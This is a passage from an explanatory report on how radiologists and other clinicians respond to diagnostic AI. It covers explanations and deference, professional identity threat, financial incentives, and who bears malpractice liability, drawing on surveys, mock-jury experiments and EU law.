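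With an equally accurate black box, the doctor would have to either keep to her own plan, which was more likely to be wrong, or give up her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think she could lose some of her integrity by deferring in this way, and she would also find it harder to account for her decision.

Others argue that doctors need only good evidence that a tool works. A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought explanations were unnecessary "as long as you show users that the tool performs well". The developers of Sepsis Watch made a similar argument when they compared their model to a blood test.

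Lim and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that researchers can test whether a model is reliable and fair without knowing how it works, and they don't claim that transparency is always necessary or always worth a loss of accuracy. They also accept that in an emergency, taking time to weigh reasons may do more harm than good.

The two sides differ most over what a doctor should do when the tool disagrees with them. Suppose that a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients and the AI does so for 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients. The AI will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about eight. The doctor's final score depends on how they settle those disagreements:

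| What the doctor does | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80 |
| Follows the AI in a random half of disagreements | 85 |
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Always picks the right side | 98 |

A good record is enough to justify the 90. A doctor who engages critically with the tool could do better, but only if the explanations help the doctor tell the eight patients from the 18. A doctor who reads the explanations and still chooses at random between the tool's judgment and their own would do worse than one who always followed the tool. The 220-physician experiment is discouraging because physicians given explanations still had great difficulty with wrong advice.

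Lim and colleagues reply that poor results call for better explanations and training, not for giving up on transparency. They also require an explanation to reflect how the model actually reached its answer. They compare an AI that invents plausible justifications afterwards to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend every decision. The PET-CT and chest X-ray experiments don't refute their argument, because they used simulated AI, whose explanations couldn't meet this standard. But the requirement also makes the argument harder to test, because supporters can always blame a disappointing result on an explanation that wasn't faithful enough.

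The lung radiologists at Urbanside engaged critically with software that gave no reasons for its results. Dr T rejected one circle and accepted two by weighing the evidence in the CT scan, which gave him much of what Lim and colleagues want an explanation to provide. Transparency may help experts engage critically with a tool, but they can also do so without it.

Good results in published tests weren't enough to get the tools used, either. The bone-age software had matched pediatric radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95 per cent of test cases, yet Urbanside's radiologists rarely changed their estimates because of it. Someone who thinks performance is enough could answer that the radiologists should have deferred to the software, or that published tests didn't prove it would work at their hospital. The managers' disappointing pilots partly support the second answer.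 Even so, the research leader predicted that people would be comfortable with an unexplained tool that performed well, and that doesn't fit what happened in two of the three departments.

### Has anyone shown that missing explanations cause wholesale dismissal?

Short experiments are poorly suited to studying a habit like dismissal, since participants look at the AI's result because a researcher has put it in front of them. A session with a handful of cases also can't show whether an explanation would get a radiologist to consider the tool's marks again after years of ignoring false ones.

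The breast radiologists at Urbanside came closest to dismissing the software entirely, but even they opened its results. A few thought it could help with very dense breast tissue. Dr B said that it "sees those calcifications better than I do", but she complained that it marked many that didn't matter.

The best test would randomly give some professionals explanations and others none during their ordinary work, then record what they did over several months. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran something close to this at a large fashion company. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, they compared a model that employees could interpret with one they could not. According to Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, employees were more likely to accept advice from the model they could not interpret. Perhaps a visible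 rule gives people something to disagree with. This result is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations kept experts from dismissing a tool, though doctors might react differently because they risk missing a cancer.

No published study appears to have randomised whether clinicians saw explanations while using a tool in practice, though one may exist. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether explanations influenced clinical decisions. In September 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still called for studies that compare a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation.

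The evidence therefore doesn't prove that missing explanations cause experts to dismiss tools entirely, and the lung radiologists show that this can't be a general rule. It better supports the narrower claim that missing explanations make disagreements harder to resolve when the expert has little else to check. Urbanside could have tested this narrower claim in 2019 by switching on the bone-age heat map for a random half of its cases.

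## Do physicians resist diagnostic AI because it threatens their status?

Some researchers think that doctors reject AI because it does work they take pride in, and that better explanations and faster software would not change this. A radiologist who has spent years learning to spot faint cancers may not welcome a program that marks them in seconds. Researchers call this identity threat, a professional's sense that a technology undermines the skills, standing or role that define the profession.

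If physicians do resist diagnostic AI because it threatens their status, some of their complaints about false alarms or missing reasons may be a respectable way to express a fear of losing it. But a hospital that has bought a poor tool can also use this explanation to blame its staff's pride.

### What a doctor stands to lose

Doctors can lose recognition for a skill when software makes that skill less rare. Each time the software succeeds, their training then looks less valuable, which gives them a motive to dwell on its mistakes.

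Physicians can also lose autonomy, the freedom to decide for themselves about a patient. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), radiation oncology staff feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "rubber stampers" of a machine's decisions. Tau, the Danish radiologist, similarly feared serving the machine. Doctors who feel this way might ignore a tool's results to show that they are still in charge.

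Finally, doctors can lose standing with colleagues, patients and employers. One participant in the radiation oncology study imagined administrators coming to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI". A clinician who fears this might avoid the tool or use it without telling anyone.

### A survey about an imaginary system

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure these fears. Between autumn 2017 and spring 2019 they surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians, recruited through medical social media groups and personal contacts. The physicians had 12.6 years' experience on average.

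All the participants read about Sherlock, an invented system modelled on IBM's Watson. Its treatment recommendations matched those of leading cancer specialists 90 per cent of the time, and each one-page recommendation came with up to 40 pages of explanation. Opacity therefore can't explain much of the threat that participants felt.

Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements. The scale ran from 1 to 6 for self-threat, the sense that using the system would damage a person's self-worth, and from 1 to 5 for the other measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship with resistance, and 1 means a perfect one.

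| Measure | What a typical statement was about | Students' average | Physicians' average | Correlation with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to recognition | Lower professional status | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| Threat to capabilities | Less autonomy at work | 3.25 | 2.72 | 0.53 |
| Self-threat | Feeling less competent | 2.78 | 1.92 | 0.49 |
| Resistance | Not wanting Sherlock to change clinical decisions | 3.58 | 3.13 | – |

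Resistance shared 28 per cent of its variation with threats to capabilities, but only 15 per cent with threats to recognition (these figures are squared correlations). When the researchers analysed both threats together and allowed for age, gender and familiarity with such systems, a one-point rise in the threat to capabilities went with 0.40 points more resistance. The figure for recognition was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance.

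The researchers conclude that threats to recognition increase resistance only indirectly, by hurting people's sense of self. In the abstract, they describe the association between this self-threat and resistance as negative, but this is probably a slip, since the correlation they report is positive. Participants seem to have minded losing control over their work more than losing prestige.

The association between capabilities and resistance may look stronger than it is because the survey statements used to measure them overlap. In one statement about capabilities, the respondent fears having less control over medical decisions. In one about resistance, the respondent doesn't want any change to how they make those decisions. Someone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whether or not the fear causes the resistance.

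Students reported more threat and more resistance than physicians. Jussupow and colleagues had expected experienced doctors to be more confident that AI could not replace their skills. But being a student made no significant difference to resistance once the analysis accounted for the threats, age and familiarity with such systems. Students may have resisted more because they felt more threatened, or because they were younger and knew less about the systems. The sample had too few radiologists to show much about differences within that specialty.

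A newer German survey, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek et al., 2026), also found that students felt more threatened by AI than clinicians did, even though the two groups had largely similar expectations of it. The survey covered 93 students and 65 clinicians between November 2024 and February 2025. People who expected AI to improve medical practice did not feel significantly less threatened than others.

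### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

Doctors who worry about their standing may have good reason. In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to assess a fictional physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three versions of the story, in which the physician used no AI, used generative AI to check the decision, or used it as the main aid in making it. The recommendation was the same in all three versions.

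| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated a physician who used AI as the main aid more than two points lower for skill than one who didn't use it. The drop was less than half as large when the physician used AI as a check. Yet the same clinicians thought AI was somewhat useful for making assessments accurate, rating it 4.30 out of 7, and 4.96 for a version customised for their hospital.

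The skills rating was the average of two questions, one of which asked how appropriate the recommendation was. The answers were closely correlated, so clinicians probably considered the same recommendation less appropriate when AI had played a part in it.

A clinician in 2024 could reasonably have worried about a colleague who relied on a language model, since these models sometimes make things up, so the low ratings need not reflect snobbery. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether fear of such ratings stops doctors from using AI. Their participants judged a stranger on paper. In a radiology department where everyone has the same detection software, using it would not make anyone stand out.

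### Loan officers who lost the final say

The clearest case of identity threat comes from a large German bank. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) examines software that approves or rejects personal loans of up to $100,000 and sets their terms. Loan consultants enter the customer's details and pass on the decision. They can't overrule it, and they don't know how the software reaches it. In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people from the company that supplied the software.

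Consultants who had made loan decisions before the software arrived felt that it had downgraded them to data entry assistants. One said the loss of flexibility was "not really great for my self-esteem". The software was equally opaque to consultants who were new to the job, some of them transferred from the front desk, but they felt empowered because it let them do work that had once required special training.

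Experienced consultants responded by putting more effort into tasks the software didn't do, such as selling other products and contacting customers before they ran into financial trouble. They also stressed that they could handle complicated questions better than the newcomers. A few entered false information. One explained that changing a customer's recorded time in Germany from one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. The newcomers were happy to show customers a rejection and treat the software as responsible for it.

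Poor software does not easily explain this pattern, because Strich and colleagues report that loan defaults fell, and the newcomers were content with the same software. But the experienced consultants also had a practical complaint, which was that the software had no field for anything else they knew about a customer. Those who entered false data may have believed that the customer deserved the loan.

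The bank's experienced staff felt most threatened, but in the medical surveys the students did. These results are compatible if how threatened people feel depends on what they expect to lose. The bank's newcomers had gained a job they could not otherwise have done, while the medical students had spent years preparing for a role that AI might change before they reached it.

Unlike the bank's staff, radiologists still sign the final report and can ignore the tool, so it threatens their status less. They can also resist it easily, because they don't need to falsify anything to get the result they want.

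### Front-line staff, managers and leaders in English radiology

Even within radiology, people have different things at stake. For *The AI of the Beholder*, Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) interviewed 40 people in the field in England, many of them in breast screening. They also observed meetings between November 2019 and July 2020. Of the interviewees, 16 treated patients, 8 combined clinical work with management, and 16 were academics or officers of professional bodies.

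Front-line staff tended to describe AI as an opponent. One said that such technologies make people "doubt themselves". Another said that if the software highlights an area the reader has missed, "it's in control of you". Managers mostly saw AI as a way to cope with staff shortages. Academics and officers saw it as a chance for the profession to grow, and one of them expected it to take over mundane tasks.

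Opacity also bothered some groups more than others. Front-line staff compared the software unfavourably with a human second reader, whom they could question. Managers and leaders, who were thinking about services or the profession as a whole, did not see opacity as much of a problem.

This pattern fits identity threat, since the people most wary of AI were those whose readings it would challenge. But they would also have to deal with its mistakes. They worried that extra recalls would make patients anxious, and they did not know who would be responsible for an error. One pointed out that readers have to read 5,000 mammograms a year to keep up their skills, and asked where the other 2,500 would come from if a machine read half.

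Another front-line interviewee said AI might be justified if there was evidence that it picked up more cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial later provided such evidence for one product. A follow-up interview could have shown whether the objection was really about evidence. Scarbrough and colleagues mainly asked people what they expected of AI, and did not compare their answers with how they used a particular tool.

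### Where the threat explanation fits badly

The three departments at Urbanside had similarly favourable attitudes to AI, so differences in attitude can't explain why only the lung radiologists regularly changed their judgments in response to it. The breast radiologists disliked the product they used but weren't hostile to AI in general.

The differences between tasks also don't fit the status explanation. The lung radiologists welcomed help with finding nodules, even though spotting one that others would miss is a skill they might want to defend. The pediatric radiologists considered bone age an easy task, so they had little prestige to protect, but they rarely changed their estimates because of the software.

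Senior doctors do not consistently reject AI. Senior clinicians explored AICare's risk curves more than junior ones did, and Sigma, one of the Danish radiologists, preferred having the software rather than junior colleagues as a first reader. Doctors may find it easier to welcome help when their position is secure.

Familiarity might also reduce the threat. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 2025 study, found that physicians who engaged more with AI, at work or privately, were more enthusiastic and less apprehensive about it. But physicians who were already enthusiastic could have chosen to use AI more.

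### Pride, a poor tool or lost income?

Money is another possible motive, and researchers can easily mistake it for pride. Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, built an economic model of doctors who earn a fee for each scan they interpret. In the model, a doctor's gain from AI on each case is

s = B − θx

where B is the money AI saves by helping with the work, θ is the profit on one paid reading, and x is the number of paid readings lost because AI can do them alone.

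As the software improves, B rises first, because AI can assist with a task while a doctor is there to catch its errors. AI must be much more accurate to work alone, so x rises later. In the researchers' illustration, θ is 0.5, B eventually reaches 0.25, and AI takes over the one reading in each case. The doctor's gain is close to 0.25 if AI can only assist, but falls to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 once AI can do the reading alone, so doctors who supported the early product would oppose the improved version.

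The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Who objects most | What they defend | What happens as the tool improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity threat | People whose reputation depends on the task | Difficult judgments that show their skill | Objections persist or grow |
| Poor tool | People who see most of its errors, whatever their rank | Any task the tool does badly | Objections fade |
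| Lost income | People who earn a fee for each reading | Readings they can charge for | Support turns to opposition once AI can replace readings |

In 2020, American radiology's professional organisations told the FDA that they supported AI as an assistant but opposed letting it interpret scans without a physician's confirmation. All three explanations could account for this position, so it doesn't settle whether physicians resist AI to protect their status. The organisations argued that the software's performance might vary between hospitals, and Fooken and colleagues say they don't attribute motives to anyone.

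American radiologists adopted computer-aided detection after Medicare began paying extra for it, although it brought no clear benefit. Income explains this better than pride or the quality of the tool. But Danish hospital doctors are salaried and don't lose a fee when software replaces a reading, so lost income probably doesn't explain Tau's fear of serving the machine.

The best test of whether physicians resist AI because it threatens their identity should be how they respond when a tool improves, although improvement can also change what is at stake for them. Radiologists at the eight American sites rejected fewer of the clot detector's flags after the first year. This is evidence against growing resistance, but the software only assisted them, and it is unclear how much it had improved. They might have responded very differently to a more accurate version that issued its own reports.

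At consensus meetings in Stockholm, radiologists trusted a second colleague's flag more than the software's, even though the software's flag was the better predictor of cancer. This may be the best evidence of bias against software. Pride could explain it, but the software may also have detected signs too faint for the radiologists to see.

An experiment could separate these possibilities better. Researchers could show radiologists identical marks on scans with known answers, and tell half that the marks came from software and half that they came from a colleague. If the software group rejected more of the correct marks, the quality of the marks could not explain the difference. Bad experiences with earlier software still could, so the researchers would also need to compare radiologists who had similar experiences with software but different amounts of status or income at stake.

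### When is an objection "resistance"?

The survey by Jussupow and colleagues measured resistance as agreement with four statements about a product nobody had used. Such answers show at best what people intend to do. A doctor who doesn't want AI to change how they order tests may still come to depend on it. Some doctors may also like the idea of AI but never open the results.

Calling doctors' reluctance "resistance" also assumes that they should accept the tool. One of the survey's statements about identity threat expresses the fear that physicians using the system will be less able to treat their patients well. A doctor could agree with this out of concern for patients, without feeling threatened. The researchers also classified some students' written comments as threats to autonomy, though these were predictions that might come true. One student feared that physicians would accept the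 system's results without thinking for themselves, which is a fair description of automation bias. Another expected physicians to have less legal protection if they went against the AI's recommendation.

In the English interviews, a manager wanted a national order to deploy AI if it could deliver equal care, so that "egos" could not override the decision. Such an order would also override anyone who had noticed a real fault. Radiologists who ignored computer-aided detection in the 2000s could have looked as if they were protecting their egos, even though the tool offered no clear benefit.

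## Who is held responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong?

A radiologist who signs a report is generally held responsible for its mistakes, even if software contributed to them. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* says that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, though opaque software can make it hard to establish what caused an error. Radiologists disagree about whether they should carry this responsibility alone. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

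### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate an automated system can be blamed for its failure even when they had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming human error. It emerged later that managers had ignored a recurring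 blockage and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated controls, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the control stick. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes but not yet on this one.

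Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not failed when it disengaged and left the crew with a confusing emergency, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

She saw the same pattern starting in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. But the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

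Blame can shift again after a longer inquiry. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, whereas the official crash investigators had focused on the crew. The head of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. Both companies plan to appeal.

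### Does a radiologist fit the description?

Radiologists have much more control than the crew of Flight 447 had. They usually have minutes to decide, can reopen the images, and can write a report that contradicts the software. If a radiologist examines a spot the software circled and wrongly judges it harmless, the error is largely the radiologist's own, and the term "crumple zone" fits poorly.

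The concept fits better when a doctor followed a wrong result with no good way to test it, as with Urbanside's bone-age estimates. The doctor could still have overridden the software, but without knowing whether that would make the diagnosis better or worse. Other people chose the tool, set its cut-off and decided how many patients the doctor should see in a day.

A diagnostic tool can contribute to a missed diagnosis while working exactly as specified. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a sensitivity of 87 per cent for software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays, which means it misses 13 of every 100 patients who have one. Nobody has to report these misses as malfunctions, so if the radiologist also misses the abnormality, the error may look like the radiologist's alone.

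However, moral crumple zones tend to form when people rush to explain a highly publicised accident. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software, and the press blamed the computer. A missed cancer can also take years to come to light, and it rarely makes the news. Most American malpractice cases end in private settlements, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. If radiologists become crumple zones, the blame is more likely to come from employers, insurers and courts than from newspapers.

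### Radiographers who had to deliver the software's diagnosis

The concept may fit other hospital staff better than it fits radiologists. Besides the breast-screening department, Galsgaard and Buch studied a Danish X-ray department where software graded knee osteoarthritis. For six months in 2022 and 2023, they followed five radiographers, who are not trained to diagnose disease. Under the new procedure, the radiographers sent each X-ray to the software, received a severity grade with arrows and a written interpretation within 25 seconds, and told the patient the result. Patients without osteoarthritis could have an MRI scan within two hours.

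On the first day, a radiographer the researchers call Alfa was about to give a patient the software's diagnosis of osteoarthritis. Beta, a more experienced radiographer who had helped choose the software, was supervising from the next room and disagreed with the result. Beta told Alfa to wait and asked a senior radiologist, who saw no osteoarthritis either. Beta then overrode the software and sent the patient for an MRI scan.

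Alfa, a radiographer, was confused after being told that the software could read images as well as a senior radiologist. Alfa also didn't know whether to tell patients that a diagnosis came from the radiographers, the radiologists or AI.

The developer told the managers that the error was probably technical, which did not reassure them. They considered having a radiographer or radiologist check every result, but Beta objected that this would use up the staff time the software was meant to save. Gamma, a radiologist, suggested training the radiographers to check the software, then withdrew the idea because it made no sense to ask them to trust a system they had to keep double-checking. Nobody answered when Beta asked whether the team still trusted the software.

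The managers kept the original procedure, limited the radiographers' role in decisions and agreed not to draw attention to the error. Radiologists would review the current images within two to three weeks, long after the patients had heard their results. Gamma half-jokingly suggested that the department's management be held responsible for the software's errors.

Alfa began to check the X-rays anyway, looking for obvious mistakes and comparing the software's written reasons with the image. If Alfa strongly disagreed, Alfa asked a senior colleague. These checks took extra time and were not part of the job. Beta thought radiographers "definitely make the decision" about what to do but "do not make the assessment" of the images. Beta later regretted the override and thought it would have been better to stay calm and see how the software did next time.

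This case shows how a moral crumple zone could form, although no one suffered serious harm or took the blame. A patient with a wrong diagnosis would have heard it from Alfa, who had neither the training to judge it nor clear instructions about when to object. The breast-screening department had a simpler rule, that responsibility was "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone", but its radiologists were unsure how this would work if they and the software made a mistake together.

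### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Few malpractice cases reach a public verdict, so researchers have tested how people assign blame in invented cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran the largest such test in radiology, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain; in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

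The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had caught the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The table shows four of the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was used | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
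| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants were much more likely to find against the radiologist when the AI's result was correct. The AI making the same mistake protected the radiologist only slightly, unless participants also knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong.

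Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic when they learn that it isn't. Or people may have taken the low error rate as a sign that the bleed was hard to see, since software that seldom misses a bleed had missed this one too.

Jurors also see a very unrepresentative sample of overrides. The London arbitrators made about 25 correct overrides for every mistaken one, but only the mistaken ones could have led to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. A jury that heard about one mistaken override and none of the correct ones could easily conclude that the arbitrators had been reckless to ignore the software.

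### The same mistake, made twice

A later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist used the AI. Its 282 participants read about another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. According to the health-care news site AJMC (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

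In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care with one reading, compared with 53 per cent with two.

The second version gave the patient no benefit, because the radiologist was wrong both times. Participants seem to have rewarded the radiologist's effort, or perhaps the forming of an independent opinion. A double review could help real patients, because the radiologist makes an initial judgment without the software's influence, but this experiment tested only how people assign blame.

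Reducing legal risk may conflict with finding disease. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists saw the software's score before they began to read, and the screening programme found more cancers with fewer readings. An American hospital that did the same might find more cancers but have more trouble defending itself against lawsuits over those it missed.

Neither experiment reproduces a trial. Real jurors hear from competing experts and lawyers and discuss the case with one another, which could weaken or strengthen their first reaction to the AI result.

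### Would doctors judge a colleague differently?

In Germany, judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, so other doctors' opinions matter more than a jury's. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked whether such experts would treat AI advice as jurors do. They surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024.

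Participants all read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, because a physician who rejected the AI's advice gave the other dose.

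| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to a physician who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. American adults and German physicians rated the same unusual dose as clearly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German physicians rated an unusual dose recommended by the AI as highly as a standard one.

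These results suggest that doctors may be fairly safe legally when they follow an unusual AI recommendation, though some legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage them from doing so. But the average ratings were all above the middle of the scale, so most participants did not condemn the physicians who rejected the advice. The case also concerned treatment, where the doctor knows what the AI is recommending, whereas a radiologist who dismisses an area circled on a scan may not know what the software has found there.

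### How might doctors protect themselves?

A doctor's simplest protection against liability is to follow the AI when unsure, particularly when it flags something abnormal. Following a false flag gives the patient an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, but rejecting a correct one leaves evidence against the doctor in the record. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the mock-jury researchers, told Penn State.

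Radiographers in the English lung-cancer study followed AI flags they doubted because they feared being held responsible. In the teleradiology survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the software.

A 2023 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues tested whether keeping AI results in a patient's file changes what radiologists do. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions between September 2020 and January 2022, once without AI and three times with AI results that the researchers had made up. The researchers told them in some sessions that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. For eight healthy patients, the AI results wrongly reported an abnormality. The radiologists recommended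 an unnecessary CT scan for these patients 51.4 per cent of the time without AI, 80.5 per cent when the AI results would be deleted, and 86.0 per cent when they would be kept.

The difference between deleting and keeping the results was statistically significant but amounted to about two decisions out of 40. The wrong advice had a far larger effect than keeping the results. The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them, though, so a record might matter more in real practice.

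Mock jurors are a little more forgiving when the doctor and the AI have both missed something, so doctors might also take less trouble over a scan that AI has cleared, though this is only an inference from the jurors' answers. In the teleradiology survey, four of the 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly after a negative result, but people may be reluctant to admit this.

Recording the reasons for an override is a more useful form of protection. A note that a circled spot was present and unchanged on a scan three years earlier would show a court that the radiologist had examined it. It could also help the next radiologist and let the hospital check which kinds of override turn out to be mistaken. But the case for such notes is also inferred, because the mock-jury studies tested a second review and information about error rates, not written reasons, and the TREWS clinicians recorded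 their evaluations of sepsis alerts in response to prompts from the system.

Another inferred response is to avoid the tool so that no record exists, but this may be less effective than it sounds. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. If the software runs automatically on every scan, any finding the radiologist missed is still on record, even if they never opened the results. A hospital can avoid this only by not running the software.

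Even then, the hospital might not face fewer successful claims. Suppose that its radiologists would miss 100 brain bleeds without AI, that every case went to court, and that juries decided as the participants at Brown did. The radiologists would lose 56 cases. With AI they might miss only 80 bleeds, half of which the software had flagged. They would lose 30 of the 40 flagged cases and 20 of the 40 unflagged ones, or 50 in total. If AI reduced the misses only from 100 to 95, with half of them flagged, they would lose about 59. Whether avoiding AI leads to fewer lost cases therefore depends on how many mistakes the tool prevents and how harshly jurors judge the rest.

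Fear of liability may also fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of software that prioritised chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, one radiologist said before the rollout that liability was making some colleagues "feel slightly vulnerable". Some users were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They felt that the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not use, gave them good grounds to override it. The interviews included only people who had agreed to take part, and none described a lawsuit.

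### The law at the end of 2026

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that German law has the same basic structure, though court-appointed experts largely take the place of the American jury. Courts in both countries mainly consider what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, so neither following nor overriding an AI tool automatically determines whether a doctor was negligent. As more doctors use a tool, ignoring it may become harder to defend.

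The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will change the law for manufacturers of products first supplied or put into use after 8 December 2026. It does not cover diagnostic software already on the market by then.

The Directive explicitly treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so, which could matter for software meant to catch cancers that would otherwise be missed. It is still uncertain when a single miss would count as a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect such software to find every cancer.

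Several provisions deal with opacity. If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

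These rights belong to people claiming compensation for an injury from a defective product. They give a radiologist no new way to find out why the software marked a spot, or to obtain the manufacturer's test data when defending against a negligence claim.

The Directive weakens one defence that could leave doctors taking the blame for an AI tool's failure. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as a radiologist, also contributed to the harm. It may still try to recover some of the money from that person under national law, and the patient can still sue the doctor for negligence.

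The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic products. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the results, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices at the end of 2026. They would make the Danish knee procedure difficult to defend if the radiographers were supposed to be the overseers.

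### Does full responsibility make doctors more careful?

There are good reasons to hold the doctor fully responsible. Patients know who is accountable, and a doctor who will be held responsible for a mistake has a strong reason to check the software's results. Eta, one of the Danish breast radiologists, read every examination in detail for this reason. If doctors could pass the blame to a manufacturer, some might check less.

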